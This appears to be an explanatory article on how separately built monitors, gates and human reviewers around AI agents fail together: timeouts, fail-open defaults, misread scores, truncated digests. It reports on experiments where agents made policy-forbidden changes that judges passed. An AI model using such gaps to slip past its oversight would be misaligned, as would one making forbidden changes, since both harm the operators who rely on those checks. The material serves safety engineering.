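# Safety failures between separately built monitoring and enforcement components

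## How monitoring and enforcement components work together

Many software safeguards combine parts built by different teams or companies. One part monitors a system, another can stop it, and a person or another service handles whatever the monitor flags. Such a safeguard can fail even when every part works as specified, because the builders made different assumptions about the data, the timing, the expected response or who is responsible for what. This happens in ordinary computing and in the tooling that companies now put around AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, often over many steps. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the model chooses its actions, their order and their number only as it runs, so nobody can check the whole sequence beforehand.

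### A refund, followed step by step

Suppose an online retailer lets an AI agent handle complaints. The support team runs the agent, the payments team runs the refund system, and an outside vendor supplies fraud scores. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken.

1. The agent proposes a tool call that would send $480 to the customer's bank account.
2. The vendor's *monitor*, a component that observes a system and reports what it judges to be a problem, compares the proposal with the customer's history. It returns a risk score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.
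3. The payments team's *gate*, a component that can allow, delay or block an action before it takes effect, reads the score. Its rule is to hold any refund that scores above 0.8, so it holds this one.
4. An alert goes to the *responder*, the person or service expected to act on an alert. Here that is an on-call fraud analyst, who looks at the customer's photographs and approves or refuses.
5. If the analyst approves, the payments database *commits* the refund. The commit is the moment an action takes effect, and from then on getting the money back means asking the customer for it.

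An *interface* exists wherever one component passes data, a decision or a duty to another, and it includes the assumptions built into each component about the other. The safeguard as a whole should have an *owner*, meaning the person, team or organisation accountable for whether it works. The steps above do not show who that is.

### Four gaps

If the monitor scores a refund at 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the payments team reads the score as a percentage and sets the gate's limit at 80, the refund goes through because 0.91 is far below the limit. A *schema* is the agreed fields, types and meanings of the data that components exchange, and these two teams agreed on everything except the meaning. An automatic format check would not catch the mistake, because the score is still a number, as the gate requires.

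OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, includes sample code meant to stop a customer-service agent from doing people's math homework. A checking model fills in a true-or-false field named isMathHomework, but the code around it trips the alarm when that field is false. The sample therefore lets math homework questions through and blocks all other requests. A companion guide, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, correctly trips the alarm when the field is true.

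Suppose the gate now reads the score correctly, but the monitor takes two seconds to produce it. The refund tool commits after half a second, and the gate isn't set to wait. The analyst gets an accurate alert after the money has gone. A related timing fault is the *stale check*, which was correct when made but no longer holds when the action commits. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, the monitor might clear the refund at noon, a second chat session might refund the same order a minute later, and the first refund might then commit based on the outdated clearance.

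In another version, the payments team sets the gate to release high-scoring refunds and send an alert, because it assumes an analyst will cancel the bad ones while the bank can still recall them. The analysts treat these alerts as informational and expect the gate to hold anything serious. As a result, nobody acts on the alert, even though it is correct and arrives early enough to be useful.

Ownership gaps can stay hidden for months. Suppose the 0.8 limit dates from when the retailer sold mugs and is too lax for coffee machines. The support team thinks the limit belongs to the refund system, which payments runs, while the payments team thinks it is customer policy, which support sets. Both teams do their own jobs properly, but neither changes the limit. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, tries to prevent this by writing every control as a list of seven items: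 who acts, the kind of action, the resource at stake, the precondition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the accountable owner. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for governing AI agents, wants each threshold to have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history, because rules otherwise gradually stop matching the obligations behind them.

All four are *interface failures*: each component meets its own specification, but the components' assumptions about each other conflict.

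### What an interface has to settle

Separately built components have to agree on more than a data format. In Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, the central server can send a proposed change to a separately built service, called an admission webhook, for approval. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* specifies that the response must repeat the request's identifier, use the same version of the message format and set a field named "allowed" to true or false. The interface also sets a timeout, 10 seconds by default, and a failure policy for when no response arrives. It divides authority between mutating webhooks, which may rewrite the change, and validating webhooks, which run after all the rewriting and can reject the result. This order guards against one webhook approving a change that another then rewrites.

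One component may not follow a timeout even when it is written in the configuration. Red Hat's *Webhook OpenShift timeout set to 13s*, a bug report on the company's version of Kubernetes, describes a server that stopped waiting for every webhook after 13 seconds, even when the webhook's configuration set a longer limit. If a team set the limit to 20 seconds and its check took 15, the answer would arrive too late to be used.

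Developers can also misread which script results have the authority to block an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach scripts (hooks) that run before a tool call and can deny it. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a script that succeeds without output neither approves nor denies the call, which goes on to the normal permission process. A script can also report through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the call, but code 1, the usual Unix signal for failure, does not. As Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* stresses, Claude Code shows an error notice after code 1 and carries on. A safety script that relies on code 1 to deny calls therefore never blocks them.

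A safeguard *fails open* if it lets actions through when a part breaks, and *fails closed* if it stops them. Kaptein and colleagues call failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees, and they want timeouts to end in a block. With that default, an outage at the fraud vendor stops every refund, including those for honest customers.

Several products fail open unless someone changes a setting. In version 2.13 of KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the capacity of Kubernetes applications, changes go through when the checking service is unavailable, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*. A broken Claude Code hook also lets the action proceed on most events, although claude.nagdy.me, a third-party guide, describes a newer setting that makes it block the action. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its separate Guardrails library, a check that cannot run, for instance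 because of an invalid model name, returns the same "not triggered" value as a check that ran and found nothing. A gate that reads only that field cannot distinguish a failed check from a clean result.

OpenAI uses "Fail-Safe" for a default that allows the action when no answer comes, while Besanson uses the term for one that denies it. Two teams could therefore agree that their components will be fail-safe and build them with opposite defaults.

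### Checking before the commit or after it

A *blocking check* must finish before an action can commit. *After-the-fact monitoring* reports on an action while it is under way or after it has committed, and cannot block it. Kaptein and colleagues regard the choice between the two as the most consequential in building such a system, because it determines what the system can prevent and what it can only record. Some companies don't have this choice. For example, a retailer that rents its agent from a third party may receive logs but be unable to intercept a refund.

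A blocking check delays every action. Besanson puts the delay at tens of seconds for one call to a strong language model, and at between microseconds and a few milliseconds for a simple local rule. Comparing a refund with a fixed limit therefore adds almost no delay, while calling a second language model to evaluate the action could double the length of each step.

Human review is even slower, and the delay grows faster than the workload. Besanson models it as a queue with alerts arriving at random. For a single analyst, the expected wait is W = ρ/(μ − λ), where λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour, μ is the number the analyst can handle per hour, and ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the analyst is busy. An analyst who averages five minutes per alert can handle twelve an hour. If six arrive per hour, each waits five minutes on average before the analyst opens it. If eleven arrive, still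 within capacity, the average wait is 55 minutes.

After-the-fact monitoring avoids the delay, but it lets through actions that turn out badly. How much harm they do depends on whether anyone can undo them. Besanson uses the term *reversibility window* for the time in which someone can still undo an action without mounting cost. The retailer might be able to cancel unspent store credit for weeks, but a bank transfer for only ten minutes. An alert that waits 55 minutes would leave time to cancel the credit but not the transfer. If reviewers cannot answer within the window, Besanson's options include hiring more of them, blocking that kind of action or refusing by default. In Besanson's worked example, an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody answers in that time.

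Reversibility is not the only consideration. For Koch, a rule suits a gate only if the relevant facts are visible before the action and the rule is crisp. An example is "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders." Koch leaves "Supplier ranking should remain fair", which does not meet these conditions, to careful design, periodic audit and human review of exceptions. A blocking check on fairness would have to replace the requirement with something simpler that a machine can test, and could then consistently enforce the wrong thing.

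### A check that runs alongside the agent

A single setting can determine whether a safety check finishes before an agent starts or runs alongside it. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers can attach an input guardrail, which checks the user's request. By default, the runInParallel setting is true, and the check starts at the same time as the agent (parallel mode). OpenAI warns that the model "may already have consumed tokens or run tools" if the guardrail triggers later. When the setting is false, the check finishes first, and a blocked request never reaches the model (blocking mode). OpenAI recommends blocking mode when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel mode when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

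For the retailer, "run tools" could mean that the refund has already gone through. Depending on the setting, the same guardrail code, returning the same verdict, can either block the refund or only flag it afterward. A late alarm still has some use because it halts the run before the agent's next step. Even halting the run needed a fix in the Python version. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists a change that stops streamed tool calls from continuing after an input guardrail has tripped, though this cannot reverse a refund issued before the verdict.

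Actions can also go unchecked because of where the checks run. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a front-desk agent passes the customer to a refund agent, neither check examines the refund call. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that performs the action. Tool guardrails do this for functions that developers write, but they don't run on the SDK's hosted tools or on certain built-in tools, such as the shell tool.

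Developers can also mark the refund tool as needing approval. The run then pauses and returns the pending request with a saved state. The application can store that state and resume the run from it once someone decides, so a busy analyst can respond much later. By then the order may have changed and earlier checks may be out of date, so the refund tool should look up the order again before paying.

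Checks that run in parallel can interfere with one another. NVIDIA's guardrail software can run several checks at once to save time, but NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns of race conditions when one of them alters the input. Another check may then read the text before or after the alteration, depending on which finishes first.

### Other ways a safeguard fails

Many bad refunds aren't caused by interface failures. If the vendor's server crashes, someone has to repair it or run a spare. If the server works and receives the right data but gives a practised fraudster a score of 0.12, the monitor has failed to detect the fraud. A better model or a different limit can help, though a lower limit that catches more fraud will also delay more honest customers. These remedies don't fix interface failures. For example, if the gate reads scores on the wrong scale, it will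 still misread a more accurate score.

A practical test is to compare each component with its own specification, then compare the specifications with each other. The first comparison would reveal the crashed server, but only the second would reveal the percentage mix-up, because each component in that case meets its own specification.

A real case can involve both a component failure and an interface failure. Suppose the monitor crashes and the gate fails open. If both teams knew this would happen and accepted the risk, the losses result from their joint decision. If the vendor believed the gate would hold refunds during an outage, the crash has exposed an interface failure that had existed since installation. Similarly, a monitor that misses one fraud in twenty is within its specification if its vendor states that rate. Those misses contribute to an interface failure when the payments team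 stops doing its own spot checks because it believes the score catches every fraud.

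## What theory says about combining safeguards

Specifications are easiest to compare when they are written as assume-guarantee contracts. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes such a contract as a specification of what a component expects from its environment, which here includes the other components, and what it must do in return. If the environment doesn't meet those expectations, the contract requires nothing of the component.

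### Contracts between components

A monitor's contract might guarantee an alert within 5 seconds of a harmful proposal, while the gate beside it holds each action for only 2 seconds and then lets it through unless an alert has arrived. Both components can pass every test their builders run. Yet an accurate alert that takes 4 seconds meets the monitor's contract and still arrives after the action has gone through. If delays were spread evenly between 0 and 5 seconds, three in five alerts would arrive too late.

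The gate's builders assumed, without writing it down, that alerts arrive within 2 seconds. Once they add this assumption to the contract, anyone can see the conflict without running either component, because "within 5 seconds" does not imply "within 2 seconds". The teams can then speed up the monitor or lengthen the gate's wait. Setting both limits to 5 seconds would still leave a small gap if the gate's clock starts when it sends the action and the monitor's clock starts when the action arrives. The gate has to wait for the monitor's limit plus the time messages spend in transit.

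The general rule is short. Write A₁ and G₁ for the monitor's assumption and guarantee, A₂ and G₂ for the gate's, E for what the surrounding system guarantees, and R for the requirement on the whole safeguard. Leaving circular dependence aside for a moment, R holds if:

- each component delivers its guarantee whenever its assumption is true;
- E and G₂ together imply A₁, and E and G₁ together imply A₂;
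- G₁ and G₂ together imply R.

Testing each component separately covers only the first condition. The 2-second gate violates the second condition. The third condition fails if, for example, the retailer requires a check on all money going out, but the agent can also issue store credit through a tool the gate doesn't cover.

Safeguards that depend on each other need extra care. Suppose the monitor sends a "still running" signal as long as the gate forwards actions, and the gate forwards actions as long as it receives the signal. If neither starts, both contracts hold but the monitor checks nothing. To rule this out, each guarantee must hold at the start, and each component must keep its guarantee at the next step whenever the other's has held so far. Both guarantees then hold at every step.

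Contracts are useful when different companies build parts of a safeguard. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) describes a company that splits a system's specification into two contracts, implements one itself and gives the other to a supplier. If the supplier's component meets its contract, the company knows that the combined system meets the overall specification. The company has to split the specification correctly, though, because a requirement missing from both contracts can go unmet even if the supplier fulfils its contract perfectly.

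The same reasoning applies to replacements. The standard monograph is *Contracts for System Design* (2018), by Benveniste, Damm and colleagues. Its general theory defines a contract as two sets, the correct implementations and the legal environments, according to Formal Methods Europe's *Book Review Contracts for System Design* (2020). A new contract can replace an old one if it permits no implementation that the old one ruled out and allows every environment that the old one allowed. A fraud monitor that answers faster, in 1 second, but needs purchase histories in a new format fails the second condition.

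These methods compare only assumptions that someone has thought to record. In a well-known case from computer security, the missing assumption was hard to see even for people proving theorems about their systems.

### Secure systems that leak when connected

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined whether systems that each keep secrets on their own still keep them when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, gives a small example in which they don't.

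Each system in the example handles secret events and public ones. A system counts as secure if someone who sees only the public events can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. System A takes in secret inputs and also produces secret outputs at unpredictable times. At some point it publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" for the total number of secret inputs and outputs so far. This reveals nothing about the inputs, because "odd" could mean, for example, one input and no outputs, or no inputs and one output.

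System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it. When the two are connected, each one's secret outputs become the other's secret inputs, and A's "stop" ends both counts, so both systems count the same internal traffic. If no secret input comes from outside, they must announce the same word. If exactly one does, it adds to only one of the counts, so one system announces "odd" and the other announces "even". Anyone who sees different announcements therefore knows that somebody sent a secret input.

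Each system hid its inputs behind random outputs, which worked as long as outsiders didn't know how many outputs there were. Connecting the systems gives outsiders a second count to compare. Both builders met the definition of security they were using. But each system needed an environment that would not publish a count of its outputs, a contract assumption that the definition had no place to record. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues point out that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

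*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property, called restrictiveness, that solves the problem because connecting systems that have it produces a system that also has it. Roughly, a secret input may not change the public part of the system's state, so a secret input followed immediately by a public input must have the same public effect as the public input alone. System B fails this test because a secret input just before "stop" flips its announcement.

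Feedback between the systems also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that non-interference, an older secrecy property, survives composition when there is no feedback, and they gave a method for preserving it when there is. Systems A and B have feedback because they send events to each other. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld write in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that working tools such as Jif and the SPARK Examiner enforce a secrecy condition that two programs can each satisfy and still form an insecure system when run in parallel.

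These are results about secrecy, and alerts and gates need not behave the same way. Gates, in fact, combine rather well.

### What a gate can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it if the next step would break a policy. Schneider calls this execution monitoring, but the mechanisms are gates because they can stop an action. Such a gate can base its decision on what the program has done so far and is about to do, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in a different run.

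Schneider proves that these gates can enforce only *safety properties*, a technical term for rules that forbid something bad and whose violations each happen at a definite point, after which nothing can repair them. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The gate needs two states to enforce this rule. It begins in "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on rejects every attempt to send.

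Secrecy is not a safety property, because whether a public output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been in other runs. A rule that paying customers must eventually get their service isn't one either, because a seller who has not delivered yet still might. A gate can prevent the seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

When several gates work together, they enforce all their policies at once, because a gate only removes possible behaviours, and removing behaviours cannot break a safety property that already held. The retailer could therefore combine one company's gate that caps refunds with another company's gate that restricts payees, and both rules would hold even if the companies had never coordinated. However, each gate may also stop some harmless actions, and in the extreme case, a set of gates that blocks everything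 satisfies every such rule.

The argument does not apply to gates that rewrite actions, since one may alter what another has already approved. Kubernetes reduces this risk by running its validating webhooks last. Schneider also lists conditions that builders must meet: the gate must be able to stop the program, the program must not be able to tamper with the gate, and the gate must detect every relevant step. The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system, and a gate that monitors for "send" must detect them all.

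"Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, but a gate cannot enforce it because the gate cannot stop the clock. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead, the gate can halt the program before it goes over. To handle this difference, *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a gate can prevent from actions that it can only observe.

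They compare two rules. The first forbids logins for three clock ticks after a failure. A gate can enforce this rule because it controls logins, even though it cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock. The second requires a delivery within three ticks of every request. The gate cannot enforce this rule because after three ticks without a delivery, the system is still within the rule and the gate has no grounds to stop it. The fourth tick then breaks the rule, and the gate has no way to prevent it.

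A gate can enforce the retailer's rule "hold every refund above the limit until an analyst approves it", but not "an analyst answers every alert within ten minutes", because it cannot make the analyst act. The gate can refuse a refund that has waited ten minutes, as in Besanson's purchase-order example, but that replaces a demand on people with a rule about the commit. If the retailer has only after-the-fact monitoring, it can observe the commit but not prevent it, however the rule is written.

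Basin and colleagues also show that if a finite-state machine can express a policy, a program can decide whether the policy is enforceable and, if it is, build the gate. For policies in a richer class, the context-free languages, no algorithm can decide enforceability in every case.

### Agents that are safe only apart

Unlike a gate, which adds a restriction, a new agent adds abilities. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two sets of abilities can each be safe even when their union is not.

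In the proof, a system consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, an agent that has all of certain capabilities gains another. The closure of an agent's starting capabilities, written cl, is those capabilities plus everything the agent gains by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. An agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The smallest case has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. The first agent has only u₁ and the second only u₂. Then:

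- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so the first agent is safe;
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so the second agent is safe;
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair is unsafe.

One agent might be able to add new payees to the retailer's accounts and the other to release payments. Together they can pay anyone they like, which is why companies have long split those duties between two employees. The pair gains this ability because the rule requires both capabilities. If every rule required only one, anything the pair could reach, one of the agents could already reach alone.

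Spera grants that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. Spera argues that the result matters for AI agents, but goes too far in concluding that a design that checks components individually before combining them has "no formal guarantee of system-level safety". The theorem shows only that such checks can miss a danger. They are enough if no rule joins capabilities from different agents to unlock something forbidden. A contract can also catch the danger. For example, if the first agent's contract lists the assumption that no partner can release payments, the conflict shows up before anyone connects the two agents.

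A more direct remedy is to pool the agents' capabilities and compute the closure of the whole set, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. This works only if the list is complete. The same three-capability case also disproves Spera's claim that the gain from adding a capability never grows as the set gets larger, a property called submodularity. Adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to {u₁} gains two. The main theorem doesn't depend on this claim.

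To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step needing several capabilities at once. An automatic rule labelled the larger benchmark, and two people checked a tenth of those labels by hand with substantial agreement. The figure suggests that joint requirements are common, but it doesn't measure how many of them unlock anything dangerous.

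The theorem is about capabilities, and it shows that safe components do not always make a safe system. It does not prove that monitors and gates fail in combination, because its model has no clock, score, alert or analyst, and nothing that corresponds to a gate timing out after 2 seconds.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that exchange messages. They prove that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe, because an agent may be harmless with one partner and harmful with another. They also argue that if agents belong to different parties and each party's monitor sees only its own agent, all the monitors can miss a harm that the agents cause jointly, even if each monitor judges what it sees perfectly. A monitor that sees all the agents avoids this problem, although judging what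 it sees may still be very hard. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them, also study whether protections that work separately still work together.

### Chains and shared causes

None of these theorems gives a rate. For that one needs probabilities, and a few invented numbers are enough to show how they combine. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful actions, the gate or responder's software reads 98% of the resulting alerts correctly, 90% of those arrive in time, and the responder acts properly on 60% of the ones that do. The share of harmful actions stopped is

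0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50.

Four components, three of which look good by themselves, stop about half of the harm. The calculation also shows where effort would pay off:

| Change to the chain | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Detection rises from 95% to 100% | 53% |
| Arrival in time rises from 90% to 100% | 56% |
| Proper response rises from 60% to 80% | 67% |

A team that owns only the monitor could make it perfect and barely change the outcome.

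The multiplication is exact if each figure is a rate among the cases that passed the previous step, as it is here. Teams often measure their parts separately instead. If the four percentages each described all harmful actions, the result would depend on how much the failures overlapped, which separate measurements don't show. The chain would stop 60%, the rate of its weakest part, if the failures overlapped completely, and 43% if they didn't overlap at all, because the failure rates of 5%, 2%, 10% and 40% would add up to 57%. Only an end-to-end test would narrow that range.

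Backups raise the opposite problem, because failures that overlap are now the bad case. Take two safeguards side by side, either of which can stop a harmful action, and let each miss 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. Now suppose a fifth of each one's misses come from a shared cause, such as a customer database that both of them read. That cause defeats both safeguards in 2% of cases. The other 8% of misses remain independent, so the joint rate is roughly

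0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0264,

or about 2.6%. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction of the failures. The shared cause accounts for only a fifth of each safeguard's misses but for about three-quarters of the joint ones.

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would cut the joint failure rate from 1% to 0.1% if all three were fully independent. If they all read the same database, the rate would fall only from 2.6% to about 2.1%, and adding more copies would never bring it below 2%. Giving one safeguard a separate source of data would help more than adding a third.

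Two monitors that report to the same analyst back each other up only in detection. In the earlier chain, adding a second, fully independent monitor would raise detection from 95% to 99.75%, but would raise the share of harm stopped only from 50% to 53%.

These calculations treat failures as random, but many interface failures aren't. If the monitor always takes 3 to 5 seconds and the gate always waits 2, no alerts arrive in time. Even if 90% arrived in time last year, that rate can't be relied on after someone changes the wait. Finding such faults requires a method for examining the design.

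### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that engineers put too much weight on broken parts, since accidents also happen when every part works but the parts interact badly. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Controllers, which may be people or machines, give commands to a process and receive feedback from it. An accident happens when their commands fail to keep the process within safe limits.

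STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method that goes with it. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They draw the controllers, the commands and the feedback, and for each command they ask how it could be unsafe. Finally they look for the circumstances that would bring this about. Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the retailer, the action might be "hold this refund":

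| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when it is needed | The gate reads a score of 0.91 as less than 1% and lets the refund through |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | The gate holds an honest customer's refund past a legal deadline |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The hold reaches the payments database after the commit |
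| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The gate drops the hold after 2 seconds while the monitor is still working |

Each of these cases can happen without any part breaking. The second row also shows that a hold is not always the safe choice, which a team thinking only about fraud can easily forget.

Controllers act on their picture of the process, which Leveson calls a process model. The model may be a variable in a program or a belief in someone's head, and it can be out of date. A check may then use stale data, for example when a second chat session has already refunded the order. The model can also become wrong after a decision. If the analyst clicks "refuse" and the command gets lost, the screen may still show the refund as refused. Better fraud scores would not prevent this error. The screen should show the refusal only after the database confirms it.

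Leveson gives particular attention to processes with more than one controller. Each controller may leave a job to the other, as the payments team and the analysts did with high-scoring refunds. They may also give conflicting commands. If a support supervisor can release a refund that the fraud analyst has refused, the result could depend on who clicked last. The retailer would have to decide whose command takes precedence and make sure the overruled person knows.

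STPA turns each of these findings into a design constraint, for example that the gate must keep its hold until the monitor responds or the system refuses the refund. Such a constraint could go into the gate's contract. The method therefore helps with the weak point of contracts, which is finding the assumptions. It still depends on what the people who draw the diagram know. If none of them knows that customers can open a second chat session, the duplicate refund won't appear in the analysis.

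Critics object that STPA lists hazards without estimating how likely they are. Even a small system can yield dozens of unsafe control actions, and a retailer with one free engineer this month needs to know which to fix first. Leveson replies that nobody can give a meaningful probability for most of them. Unlike wear in a bearing, a software design flaw is either there or not, and it causes harm whenever the right circumstances arise. A team that relies on a made-up probability may therefore ignore a serious hazard. Teams can rank hazards by the severity of the loss instead, and early in a project they can often design a hazard out for less than it would cost to argue over its likelihood.

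The reply is convincing for the misread score, because that fault lets through every refund the gate should have held and takes a one-line change to fix. It is less convincing for the analysts, because the retailer can count how many alerts they answer properly and in time. It should use a figure such as a 60% response rate to decide where the free engineer goes.

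## Experiments on checks and gates for AI agents

Researchers can test safeguards for AI agents in simulated workplaces, where they count how often a check fails and repeat the same task without it. In tau2-bench, a widely used simulation, an agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and a written policy states which changes are allowed. The airline's booking system does not check cancellations against this policy, so it carries out any cancellation the agent requests, even one the policy forbids.

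### Forbidden changes that a judge approved

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 of these customer conversations: 90 tasks, two OpenAI models from April 2025, four safeguard settings and three repetitions of each. Im then scored every conversation in four ways:

- Final-state scoring compares the database afterwards with the benchmark's correct answer.
- A judge, which is another language model, reads the transcript and returns pass or fail.
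- A second version of the judge also receives the policy document.
- A simple rule asks whether the task called for a change to the data and whether the agent made one.

Companies that run agents rarely have a correct answer to compare with, so many of them use a judge as an after-the-fact monitor.

When Im asked the judge twice about the same conversation, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with final-state scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that final-state scoring failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that final-state scoring failed.

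To find out which method was wrong, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand without seeing any of the scores. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change it should have refused. The judge passed all 11, and it still passed 10 when Im gave it the full transcript instead of a shortened one. Adding the policy document didn't help. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. With the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations the two labellers had marked as fully correct. A company that used this version to block actions would stop most of its legitimate work.

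The simple rule caught all 11, as expected, because it tests for the same condition used to count them: the agent made a change in a task that called for none. The rule also needs someone to specify in advance which requests call for a change. When a change is needed, the rule accepts any change, so it missed 25 conversations in which the agent changed the wrong thing or acted at the wrong time.

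### A gate that read a shortened record

Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 conversations, or 11.1%. All but two of these happened at the airline, where many tasks require the agent to refuse.

Im then added three safeguards, one on top of another, and calls them all gates, although only the third can block a proposed change. In the first, a checking model compares each proposed change with the policy and records any objection, but the change goes ahead anyway. The second also sends the objection back to the agent, which can revise its proposal up to twice before its last version goes ahead. The third blocks a change that still fails the check and hands the conversation to a person.

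The full set of safeguards did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. Im's counts imply that these fell from 60 to 54, while the number of needed changes that the agents never made rose by 36. The clearest difference was in the shop with GPT-4.1, where 17 conversations that came out right without the safeguards came out wrong with them, and only 4 changed from wrong to right. In a single comparison, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but Im made eight comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 24%. The numbers are also too small to rule out a modest benefit. At the airline with GPT-4.1 mini, for example, 11 conversations had a forbidden change only without the safeguards and 4 had one only with them.

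To see why the shop's results had got worse, Im traced two conversations step by step. The checking model received only a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If the digest still exceeded 6,000 characters, it shrank to the last 8 messages.

In the first conversation, a customer asked for a legitimate change to an order that was still pending. The shop's system had returned a 1,304-character record with the order status at character 950, so the cut removed the status. The checking model rejected the change five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing in the conversation confirmed that the order was pending, and the third safeguard then ended the conversation.

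In the second conversation, several long records pushed the digest over its limit, and the shorter version left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. The checking model rejected a valid cancellation and return three times, twice because it found no proof of identity, and the agent gave up. The log shows a completed conversation in which no safeguard blocked anything. The judge passed both conversations.

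This is an interface failure. The program that built the digest kept to its length limits, and the checking model rejected changes for which it had no evidence. But the model treated anything missing from the digest as missing from the conversation. Im had built both parts, so such a mismatch can occur even without separate teams. The files for the human labellers had a similar cut, which Im repaired before labelling began.

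Nobody knows how many of the other failures had this cause. Long records were common in the shop, where 59.4% of the system's replies exceeded 800 characters, compared with 27.5% at the airline. But Im published the results without repairing the digest and rerunning the experiment. The two traced conversations also explain only why the checking model rejected good changes, not why it let forbidden ones through at the airline.

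### Gates that look up the facts

A gate can avoid the digest problem by reading the database itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such gates on the airline tasks. Each is a short program without a language model. Before the agent cancels a booking, for example, the gate looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. It then either allows the cancellation or rejects it with a reason, in which case the agent can try something else.

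With GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak model, the share of runs that ended in the correct state rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that Reddy and colleagues did not repeat. The stronger model still attempted changes that the gates rejected in 43 of 250 runs.

The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement with the weaker model, and it was right all 161 times it rejected a change. Another gate was right in only 5% of its rejections. A team that looked only at the overall improvement would have kept both gates. The gates added little in the shop, because its tools already enforce their own rules.

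These gates fail open: if one of them crashes, the software records the error and lets the change through.

Reddy and colleagues also had to prevent a mismatch between the gate and the scoring in their own experiment. The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's actions on a fresh copy of the database, which has no gates. A cancellation that the gate had rejected could therefore succeed during the replay and count against the agent, so the researchers deleted rejected actions from the log before scoring.

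*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a similar gate on the same airline tasks. In 100 runs with the gate, the agent made no change that broke the gate's rules. This tests the software more than the rules, since the researchers used the same rules to check for violations. In a more informative test, the gate allowed all 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions when they came in the right order. In one live run, the gate refused a flight change from the reference solution because the agent had requested it before upgrading the customer's basic ticket. The policy requires the upgrade first.

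These gates seem to have worked better than Im's, but the models, rules and scoring all differed. A direct comparison would require giving Im's checking model the complete record and changing nothing else. Lookup gates also work only for the crisp rules that Koch would assign to a gate.

### Good on single actions, little help over whole tasks

Gates based on language models can perform well in tests of single decisions and still change few outcomes. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studied this with agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. The gate, called a guardrail, is a second model that receives the user's request, the current screen and the agent's next proposed action. It allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe.

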